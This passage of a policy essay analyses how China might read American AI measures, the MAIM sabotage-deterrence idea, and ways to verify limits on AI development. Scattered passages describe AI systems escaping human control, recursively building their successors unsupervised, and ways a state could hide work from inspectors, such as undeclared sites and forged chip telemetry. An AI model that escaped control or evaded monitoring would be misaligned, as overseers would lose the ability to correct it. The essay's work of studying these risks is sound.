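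Even experts who expect AGI disagree about whether it would give anyone decisive power. Lee saw no "giant-step function" in the history of AI and thought rivals would quickly catch up with a company that made a breakthrough a few months early. Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong argued in June 2026 that China's strengths in energy and industrial uses of AI could erode the American lead (Chow 2026, *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'*). Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. President Trump, however, claimed in September that the United States led by at least a year.

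The weakness of Lee's argument is that catching up later would not help a country that its rival had already disarmed. Some Chinese academics take that possibility seriously enough to translate work on it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) introduced Chinese readers to a report by RAND, an American research organisation, and highlighted the idea that both countries want to avoid losing their "capacity for self-determination". Yuan works at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, which noted that the views were RAND's.

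Experts also differ over whether American companies and the government act together. Di writes that right-wing technology investors have become the main financiers of the Trump administration and a main source of its senior officials. According to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which relayed a Global Times report, other Chinese experts argued in September 2026 that Americans who wanted to slow AI and those who refused shared the aim of containing China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily called the appeals for restraint from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

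Trump called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that only China was happy about. The AI companies may still agree with him about staying ahead of China, but their public disagreement with him over how fast to build the technology is hard to reconcile with a coordinated plan.

The remaining dispute is whether American policy is stable. An article on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, traces one continuous pursuit of AGI leadership from the Obama administration to Trump's second term. This account is too neat, because it makes Stargate the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure that President Biden signed a week before Stargate's announcement. Chinese experts had also split over the November 2026 chip rule. Chen Hong saw haste and departmental rivalry in it, while Zhu Feng saw a lasting choice to compete.

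Transformer describes a sharp break between the Biden and Trump administrations. Biden's officials restricted chip exports partly because they feared that China would reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", and the new administration tried to spread American technology abroad. But both policies were meant to keep the United States ahead, so a Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that Washington keeps changing its methods but not its aim.

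### A race made in America?

In a 2026 book chapter, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher at the University of Cambridge, concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting geopolitical dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage with approval.

The Transformer article by one of his co-authors shows how American companies have used the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have since backed campaigns that cited China as a reason not to regulate AI.

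China's published plans mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and Beijing has not made a concerted effort to pool its scarce compute for one large project. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes economic targets for 2030: a $100 billion AI industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. Chan (2026), a Brookings scholar, told Congress that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China does promise to explore paths to "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which sounds much less ambitious.

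The best reply is that Chinese companies have become more ambitious than the plans. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors he was devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist quoted in the article, notes that Moonshot has the same goal and that other Chinese companies talk about AI that improves itself. He thinks the companies take these ideas more seriously than most people believe, though he calls himself an outlier on this. But Chinese companies have far less compute than their American rivals, and their ambitions are weak evidence of what Xi believes.

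More authoritative texts have also begun to discuss very powerful AI. China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might make "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" and compete with humanity for control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that threatened human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

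The *Qiushi* article weakens the claim that only Americans are preoccupied with superintelligence, but it does not show that China is racing to build it. It warns of AI that has its own goals, rather than AI that obeys Washington. The blogger who reported on the article thinks Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses four ways of interpreting events in China to judge how far the country is pursuing AGI. He thinks China's approach is best understood as a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and it might never do so. This counts against the American claim that China is already committed to the race, and also against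 a confident claim that it never will be.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, his argument should not comfort Beijing much, because it would mean that the United States was racing alone, believing it needed to extend its lead. Rendall and colleagues partly answer this by pointing to the sale of H200 chips to China, which suggests that Washington has not raced consistently either. But they warn that the story of a race could come true if China felt compelled to respond to it. In a sign of that pressure, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 complained that the new American plan's talk of a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

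### Containment without a bid for dominance

A government can doubt that AGI is coming and still believe the United States is trying to contain it. A Chinese carmaker or hospital that can't buy good chips is worse off now, whether or not anyone ever builds AGI. China's leaders also describe AI's importance in terms that don't depend on superintelligence. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and in September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States.

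To fear an American bid for dominance, Chinese leaders would have to believe that Washington wants dominance, that AGI will arrive soon, and that it would give its owner an irresistible lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official in Beijing sees an 80% chance that Washington would like such a lead, a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and a 25% chance that AGI would provide the lead if it did arrive. Multiplying these puts the danger at 4%. Although this official is deeply suspicious of Washington, he has more reason to object to American chip controls than to prepare for American rule.

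Suppose a technical breakthrough raises his second estimate to 80% and his third to 50%. The danger rises to 32%, although his opinion of Washington hasn't changed. Chinese fears could therefore grow quickly without any new American policy. Sheehan told Thompson that Americans fit every development into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders judge new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If so, new evidence might change the leaders' minds.

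Di distrusts American motives but is not afraid. He writes that Americans hope to win the strategic competition by reaching the breakthrough before China, which is close to accusing them of a bid for dominance. But he thinks they are chasing something that may not exist, and that American companies mainly take comfort in the dream as Chinese rivals overtake them. A government that agreed with him could wait for the bubble to burst.

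A Chinese leader who doubts AGI could still fear that decades of better American AI would leave China weak. In July 2026 Xi compared AI's importance to that of the steam engine and electricity and warned of "new historical injustices", according to CoinGeek's *China rivals US as global AI leader title; Chip shortage looms*. Transformer treats a similar comparison by China's planning agency as a sign that Beijing does not regard AI as a decisive weapon. But steam-powered gunboats helped Britain defeat China in the Opium War of 1839–42, and Chinese leaders often invoke the century of humiliation that followed. A leader who feared a repeat would have good reason to build a Chinese chip industry and win customers abroad, but little reason to rush to train the largest model.

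## What these readings mean for deterring a dominance bid

MAIM is a proposed regime in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Under it, a government has to act on its reading of a rival's AI programme. If Beijing thinks the United States is trying to contain China, it has reasons to protest and retaliate, but little reason to attack a data centre unless it also suspects a bid for dominance. MAIM therefore depends partly on which American measures Beijing sees as part of such a bid.

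### The American measures side by side

The table compares the measures by features that might affect how China sees them. The last column gives the reading that Chinese sources most often support, and all the entries are judgements.

| Measure | Denies China something? | Stated purpose mentions dominance? | Visibly military? | Touches Taiwan? | Can Washington reverse it? | Prevailing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
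| CHIPS Act subsidies | No | No | No | Indirectly | Not once companies have spent them | Competitiveness |
| CHIPS Act guardrails | Yes, foreign investment | No, but officials want to "stay ahead" | No | Indirectly | Yes | Containment |
| TSMC's Arizona plants | Not directly | No | No | Yes | Barely | Competitiveness, at Taiwan's expense |
| Export controls | Yes, chips, tools and rented computing | No, but Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead | Only in their justification | Indirectly | Yes, quickly | Containment |
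| Stargate | No | No | No | Indirectly | Barely | Disputed among scholars |
| AI Action Plan | Partly, influence over standards | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Containment, though some scholars say dominance |
| Genesis Mission | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Competitiveness |
| Military AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Competitiveness among officers, closer to dominance in official papers |

The containment reading is most clearly associated with American efforts to deny China technology. The CHIPS Act comes closest to a controlled comparison, because in a single statement Chinese trade bodies objected to its subsidies and its guardrails on different grounds.

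Chinese officials come closest to describing a bid for dominance when they discuss American military strength, although Beijing was already using such language in 2019, before the recent buildup. The word "dominance" in an American document seems to matter less, since Fudan researchers still read the Genesis Mission as tougher competition and PLA authors still treated American military AI as a model. Taiwan changes the tone of the complaints, which become accusations of theft, more than it changes how China reads the buildup.

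Chinese ministries protest loudly about export controls, which Washington has tightened and loosened within months, while the debate about Stargate's data centres takes place mostly among academics. If Beijing were afraid, it should worry more about permanent assets than about rules the next president could cancel. Its complaints may partly reflect what it hopes to bargain away, since protest can change a rule but can't remove a data centre that has already been built.

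The table's eight rows are too few to establish what causes what, because five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways and most of those combinations never occur. Ministries comment on export controls, the Taiwan Affairs Office on TSMC, scholars on Stargate and officers on drones, so an apparent difference between two measures may only reflect who was speaking. Timing also complicates the comparison, since Beijing reacted to the CHIPS Act before ChatGPT existed.

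### A threshold for sabotage

A simple model shows how much can depend on a small difference in suspicion. All its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the probability that an American project is a real bid for dominance, *L* the loss to China if it is and nobody stops it, and *C* the cost of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, China should act when *p* is above 20%.

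Now suppose that a very large data-centre project appears. Such projects accompany 90% of real bids, but also 60% of ordinary buildups, because companies need data centres to serve customers. By Bayes' rule, a government that previously thought a bid 10% likely would revise its estimate to

(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 14%

and leave the project alone. A government that started at 20% would arrive at

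(0.90 × 0.20) / (0.90 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

and sabotage it. Both governments saw the same data centre and drew the correct inference from it. They acted differently because of what they had believed before construction began.

Either government could still be wrong. The one that attacks when the probability of a dominance bid is 27% has a 73% chance of attacking an ordinary buildup, while the one that waits at 14% has a one-in-seven chance of letting a real bid proceed.

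A second sign of the same strength, such as a presidential promise of dominance, would raise the calmer government's estimate from 14% to 20%, which is exactly the threshold. That calculation assumes the two signs are independent, which they rarely are. For example, a president who likes large projects will probably boast about them whatever their purpose.

The threshold also depends on the kind of sabotage. If a covert cyberattack brought China a loss of only 5, the threshold would fall to 5%, and even the calmer government would have attacked before the data centre appeared. If an attack that brought a loss of 20 had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the threshold would rise to 40% and both governments would wait. Effective sabotage that brings China only small losses therefore makes a deterrent threat more believable and false alarms more common.

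Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. In the model, such defences would mean that China needed to be much more certain before acting, but its attack would be far more violent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a comparable threshold for a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* a cost the attacker pays either way. The prize must then exceed

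(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π

With invented values of 10 for *I* and 100 for *D*, the prize must be worth more than 120 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and more than 1,000 if it has a 10% chance. When both sides' missiles can survive an attack, neither has much reason to strike first, and both can safely wait. The paper argues that waiting is not safe in a race to AGI, because the winner would either dominate the loser or lose control of its system and ruin them both.

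That argument implies an enormous *L*. If *L* were 1,000 in the sabotage model, the threshold would be 2%, and almost any large data centre would justify an attack. Governments do not appear to behave this way. Their leaders may not believe the estimate of the loss, may expect sabotage to fail, or may fear retaliation much more than the model allows.

The model also leaves out China's possible fear that an American project might escape human control. That fear could lead China to sabotage the project even if China still held the competitiveness reading.

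### What a rival can observe

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither country can watch the other well enough for MAIM to work. Chips, compute and data centres are the easiest to count, but progress may come from better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 surprised senior American officials because its developers had needed much less infrastructure than their American competitors. Progress may also happen too suddenly for spies to report it in time, and in many laboratories at once. The spying that lets a country monitor a rival also lets it steal the rival's work, so monitoring can itself provoke a crisis.

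Arnold describes two ways Washington could misjudge China. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. He thinks Chinese spies may have the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax. But they would still have to cover at least a dozen laboratories, and stolen files might not reveal what the government intended to do with a model.

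In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from most civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres and identifiable chips. They acknowledge that this could change if companies learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less compute.

Katzke and Futerman show that a huge project would be hard to hide, but a rival also needs to know what the project is for. Stargate is a problem for their view because its sites are among the largest in the world and have an obvious commercial use. In the model, 60% of ordinary buildups include a giant data centre. If only 5% did, a giant data centre would be far better evidence of a bid, and would raise the calmer government's estimate of the chance of one from 10% to 67%.

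In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja replied to Arnold and other critics. They accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but say these dangers come from superintelligence itself, and that states would fear a rival's project and consider stopping it with or without MAIM. In their view, MAIM would at least add agreed warnings, graduated responses and eventually inspections.

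This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the fear, but it is less persuasive about the readiness to act on that fear. A government that has prepared its cyberattacks and persuaded others that such attacks are legitimate can carry out sabotage more easily and with less backlash, so it will attack on weaker suspicion. Until inspections exist, MAIM could increase the number of false alarms even though it did not create the suspicion behind them.

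### Would China expect to lose everything?

China's leaders would sabotage an American bid only if they believed that American superintelligence would ruin them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether one country could gain such a decisive advantage over another that was only months behind. They also doubted that governments would have the foresight to take drastic action.

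Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first point by describing an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The first country to achieve this might turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one. On the second point, they say Chinese analysts are probably as alert to this possibility as American ones. They add that spy agencies and cyber commands routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology.

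The argument about routine is the stronger of the two. Chinese hackers could map an American laboratory's network without anyone in Beijing believing in superintelligence. But Xi would probably need to believe in it before he ordered an attack that might start a war. China's limits on H200 purchases suggest that he does not expect an imminent American breakthrough.

Delaney knew of this reply when he wrote *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which breaks the argument into three claims. He put a 70% probability on China expecting to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power. If China did expect this, he thought there was a 60% chance it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he thought there was a 60% chance that Washington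 would back down. The probability that all three claims hold is therefore about 25%.

Delaney's first figure is a forecast. He expects China's awareness to grow as AI improves, so the figure is compatible with Beijing being calm today. His reasons for doubt fit much of the Chinese evidence. He writes that scepticism that current models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in America, so an American success could surprise them. China might also expect to catch up quickly, or trust its nuclear weapons to protect it. He thinks an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every missile, and that dozens of warheads might survive.

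In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) list three things a rival might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Enough doubt about any of them could prevent a war by keeping the danger the rival perceives below the level at which it would attack.

Private ownership of the AI laboratories may do little to strengthen the third doubt. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at Go as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, the fact that Stargate's main customer is OpenAI rather than the Pentagon will not reassure them.

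### An unstable balance

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM the month it appeared. As Mazarr later summarised their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. The two governments would watch each other so anxiously that they could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

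The RAND authors also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, because a state would lose its programme whether it halted or was sabotaged, and so may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centres, and might avoid a full recursion if it knew this step was the most likely to bring an attack. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, other states would learn that it was hostile.

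If China treated better security as a sign of a bid for dominance, it could badly misjudge a laboratory that was only protecting itself from thieves. American companies have ordinary reasons to improve their security, including criminals, competitors and the copying that Washington attributes to Chinese firms. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure to make a surprise attack less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. These measures would protect a country from an attack prompted by a false alarm, but they would also protect a real bid.

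Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. But an ambiguous red line would be harder to enforce against a recursion. A cyberattack that cut off a country's electricity would be obvious, while a recursion would happen inside servers and might look much like the automated programming that AI companies already do.

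The RAND authors called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act and sabotaging it is self-defence. They are right if the project really is a bid for total dominance. If China mistook a commercial data centre for part of such a bid and attacked it, it would sincerely believe that it was defending itself, while Americans would see an unprovoked attack. This is the kind of misunderstanding the spiral model describes, and the damage to the data centre would prolong it.

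Mazarr thinks the sudden transition behind these fears is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. He writes that most reports on Chinese officials' perceptions do not find them expecting a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If that remains true, MAIM's threat of sabotage may be less dangerous than the RAND critique suggests and less effective than MAIM's proponents hope.

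### The Manhattan Trap

According to Katzke and Futerman, the case for an American race to superintelligence rests on the assumptions that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and understand this. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, then try to show that they make racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has reason to attack the project before it is finished. Washington could avoid an attack in three ways, but none supports racing. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and Washington would have no rival to beat. Washington might try to keep the project secret, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the United States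 would not have a comfortable lead that gave it time for safety work.

Two dangers remain even if China never attacks. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic if it escaped control, and the rapid progress needed to gain such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the system did obey its owners, the few people in charge could use it to overpower American democracy as well as China.

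Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. If *q* is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint yields 10*q* on average and racing yields 1 + *q*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *q* is above about 11%.

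The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint for restraint to be the better choice. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Many Americans who favour a race probably value victory that highly, because they expect to control the system and think a world led by the United States would be better than one shared with the Communist Party. Katzke and Futerman describe three dangers that are reasons to lower that value, but they take no position on how likely a loss of control would be.

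*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) addresses some of this uncertainty with a model in which nobody knows whether or when superintelligence is possible and some states are better placed to build it. It calculates how high the costs must be before a moratorium serves each state's own interests.

The Manhattan Trap makes its strongest case when both governments hold the same beliefs. But the evidence from China suggests that Beijing is planning for a long industrial contest, while many Americans think they are in a race to superintelligence. Washington might then race against a rival that was not racing, and China might not try to stop it. The American government would avoid conflict with China because Beijing had failed to see the threat, but the dangers of losing control and concentrating power would remain.

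### False alarms and missed bids

The first possible error is to mistake competitiveness for a bid for dominance. Suppose China secretly corrupted a training run at an American company that was building a better office assistant. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but this company would not know which line it had crossed. If Washington traced the attack, it would probably tighten secrecy, move important work to guarded sites and take more control of the laboratories. Each step would make the American programme look more like the Manhattan Project that China had feared.

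Caution about war reduces this risk for the most violent forms of sabotage. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. But they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

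The opposite error is to miss a real bid hidden among ordinary measures. A bid would need chip plants, data centres, electricity, government science and military customers, and Washington can justify each of these on other grounds. Delaney points out that the United States could increase its compute and the size of its training runs gradually, so that no single step would prompt China to intervene. Washington would not have to deny China anything, since it could keep selling older chips while the decisive work went on inside American laboratories.

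Beijing protests denial more consistently than any other feature of the American buildup, but denial is a poor indicator of a bid for dominance. China can infer from export controls that Washington wants to stay ahead, but can learn little from them about whether an American company has let its models take over their own development, the step Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter. Chinese intelligence may be watching for that step more closely than the ministries' complaints suggest.

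Failing to recognise a bid for dominance could also expose China to attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study first released as a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, finds that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when a rival wants to prevent one. If the United States reached AGI first, it might target the Chinese data centres closest to catching up.

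Lowering the threshold for sabotage would let fewer bids through but produce more false alarms. A government could also move towards sabotage without any new American measure. Mazarr allows that a single, profound breakthrough in AI might force governments to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. If such a breakthrough doubled the calmer government's initial estimate from 10% to 20%, the data centre it had decided to leave alone would now exceed its threshold for sabotage.

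## Reassurances that could make the buildup easier to read

An American president could promise not to seek dominance in AI without giving anything up, and a president who was seeking it would have the most reason to make that promise. The promise should therefore barely change a Chinese analyst's estimate of American aims. To change that estimate, Washington would have to signal its intentions by making a sacrifice that a government seeking dominance would refuse to make.

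### Which costs carry information

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two classic ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more. A state must pay instalment costs later whatever it does. It pays reducible costs upfront but can recover some of them, depending on how it behaves.

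*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET brief, applied all four kinds of costly signal to AI. Public promises to test models would tie hands, and building the test facilities would be a sunk cost. Tracking the chips in data centres would be an instalment cost, and investing in interpretable models would be a reducible cost.

Most of this theory concerns threats, and reassurance is harder. Patell and Guest point out that sunk costs can't separate a restrained America from an aggressive one. Both would want to avoid a preventive attack, and the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it, so it would accept sunk costs at least as high. Tied hands, or promises that leaders would be punished for breaking, are also weak reassurance. American voters might forgive a president who broke a promise to Beijing if the United States benefited, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country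 that had become too powerful to resist.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that for reassurance to work, trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. His example is Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model in which two states meet twice and each time either cooperate or defect. If both defect, both get 0, and a state that cooperates alone loses 1. A peaceful state gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when it alone defects. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. The first meeting matters less than the second. If it matters too little, a hostile state will cooperate at first and defect later, when there is more to win. If it matters too much, a peaceful state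 won't risk cooperating.

The payoffs show how large the first step should be. Let *t* be the probability that each state gives to the other being peaceful, and let *α* be the importance of the first meeting relative to the second. When *t* is below one half, cooperation identifies a peaceful state if

2*t* ≤ *α* ≤ 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

With trust at 20%, the first step should matter between 40% and 67% as much as what follows, but with trust at 10% the range is only 20% to 25%. Distrustful governments should therefore start smaller, and they have less room for error in choosing how big the first step should be.

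When Yoder and Haynes tested the game in a laboratory, middling stakes worked best, as the model predicts. But peaceful players still often failed to cooperate, and low initial trust did more harm than the model predicts. Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, found a related bias in a survey experiment on the American public. People took another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but doubted its conciliatory gestures. Neither experiment involved Chinese leaders, though Caspar Weinberger's reaction to Gorbachev suggests that senior officials can think this way too. If Chinese leaders do, Washington would have to offer more reassurance than the model requires, and one new chip ban could undo it.

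### Seven options compared

The table gives a judgement of seven steps Washington could take. The last column covers only what Beijing has said or done in public.

| Option | What it would show | What a cheat could still hide | Cost to the United States | Chinese interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on automated AI research | That AI is not developing its own successors unsupervised | Small experiments | High, unless China slows too | Xi wants human control of AI but has proposed no limit |
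| Notice of very large training runs | The size, date and owner of the biggest projects | Runs split up or disguised as customer use | Fairly low, though competitors would learn companies' plans | None |
| Inspection of data centres | What a declared site is doing | Undeclared sites | High, in secrets and security | None |
| Chip-based verification | Whether chips have followed agreed rules | Work on other chips, or forged readings | Years of engineering | Suspicion of hidden features in American chips |
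| Incident channels | Whether a breach was an accident | Nearly everything about aims | Low | Agreed in September 2026 |
| Narrower aims for export controls | How far behind Washington wants China to stay | A broad aim behind a narrow text | Possibly some of the American lead | Strong, but Beijing wants the controls lifted |
| Separating civilian from military compute | Which sites serve the armed forces | Models copied from one to the other | High, since the Pentagon uses commercial models | None |

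Beijing has shown most interest in the channel, which reveals least about American aims, and in looser export controls, which it wants for its own reasons. It has not asked for the steps that would best help it judge whether the United States is seeking dominance. This is consistent with a leadership that mainly resents containment. Beijing may also be reluctant to request inspections that it would then have to accept itself.

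### What inspectors could find

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that nobody has an equivalent for AI. An inspector in a data centre can count the chips and measure their power use, but the chips emit nothing that shows whether they are being used to build an office assistant or a superintelligence.

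Engineers have made some progress on the easier problem of telling what kind of work a chip is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy by reading chips' existing activity counters once a second. If the same error rate applied to permitted work, checking 1,000 such jobs would produce 18 false alarms. The result also depends on the chip's owner being unable to forge the readings. Preventing forgery would require tamper-resistant hardware, signed data and protection for the monitoring software.

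A verifier could also check a data centre from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic entering and leaving the data centre, and that the owner later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Joint monitoring of the fences and gates is simpler still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) judged it feasible in under two years and cited the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. Since any one method can fail, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some outside them and some that rely on people, such as whistleblowers.

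All of this applies only to data centres that Washington has declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider undeclared ones the weakest point of any agreement. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, using public sources and looking only for large sites, located the buildings that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner.

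For now, a bid for dominance that needed a site as large as the Stargate campus at Abilene would be hard to hide, because the campus is about 80 times the size that satellites might miss. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the compute needed for dangerous AI to fall, so a bid could eventually fit into buildings that look like ordinary warehouses. They also assess only technical feasibility, not the legal and political obstacles, which would be enormous for American data centres.

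### What a passed inspection is worth

Consider again the government that will sabotage an American project if it thinks the chance of a dominance bid is above 20%, and suppose that its estimate is exactly 20%. Washington then lets inspectors in. With invented numbers, the inspection clears 90% of ordinary projects and, because it is imperfect, 30% of real bids. If the project passes, the estimate falls to

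(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 8%

The government would now leave the project alone, but it would still be tempted by the cheap covert cyberattack, which was worthwhile above 5%. Even a fairly good inspection would therefore not end every kind of sabotage.

If the project fails the inspection, the estimate rises to 64%. But 10% of ordinary projects also fail, so more than a third of all failures would be false alarms. An agreement would need a second inspection, or at least a period for explanations, before anyone acted on the first result.

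Hidden sites would make a passed inspection weak evidence. If moving the real work elsewhere let 80% of bids for dominance pass, a pass would lower the estimated chance of such a bid only from 20% to 18%. How much China can learn from visiting a declared data centre therefore depends on how well inspectors can find undeclared chips.

### Experiments too small to see

Rivals have the most reason to fear AI systems that take over developing their successors. A government could declare a limit, such as requiring people to approve every new model an AI system designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods others could use to check such a rule.

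Some AI research is hard to detect because it needs very few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a frontier laboratory must eventually run larger tests, which are easier to detect.

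Automated researchers are easier to copy and hide than human ones, which could make inspection harder, but monitoring everything they do would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people. Scher suggests having an AI system screen a company's code and report only violations. He also suggests stationing permanent auditors inside companies, much as American regulators have kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978.

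The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. A similar clause for AI could deter some cheating, but governments might be just as slow to use it.

Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to superintelligence, and his methods are meant for a ban with criminal penalties. A reassurance could be much looser. A declared limit on automated research would still help show that the United States isn't seeking dominance, because an American government racing for dominance would be giving up its fastest route.

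### Promises built into chips

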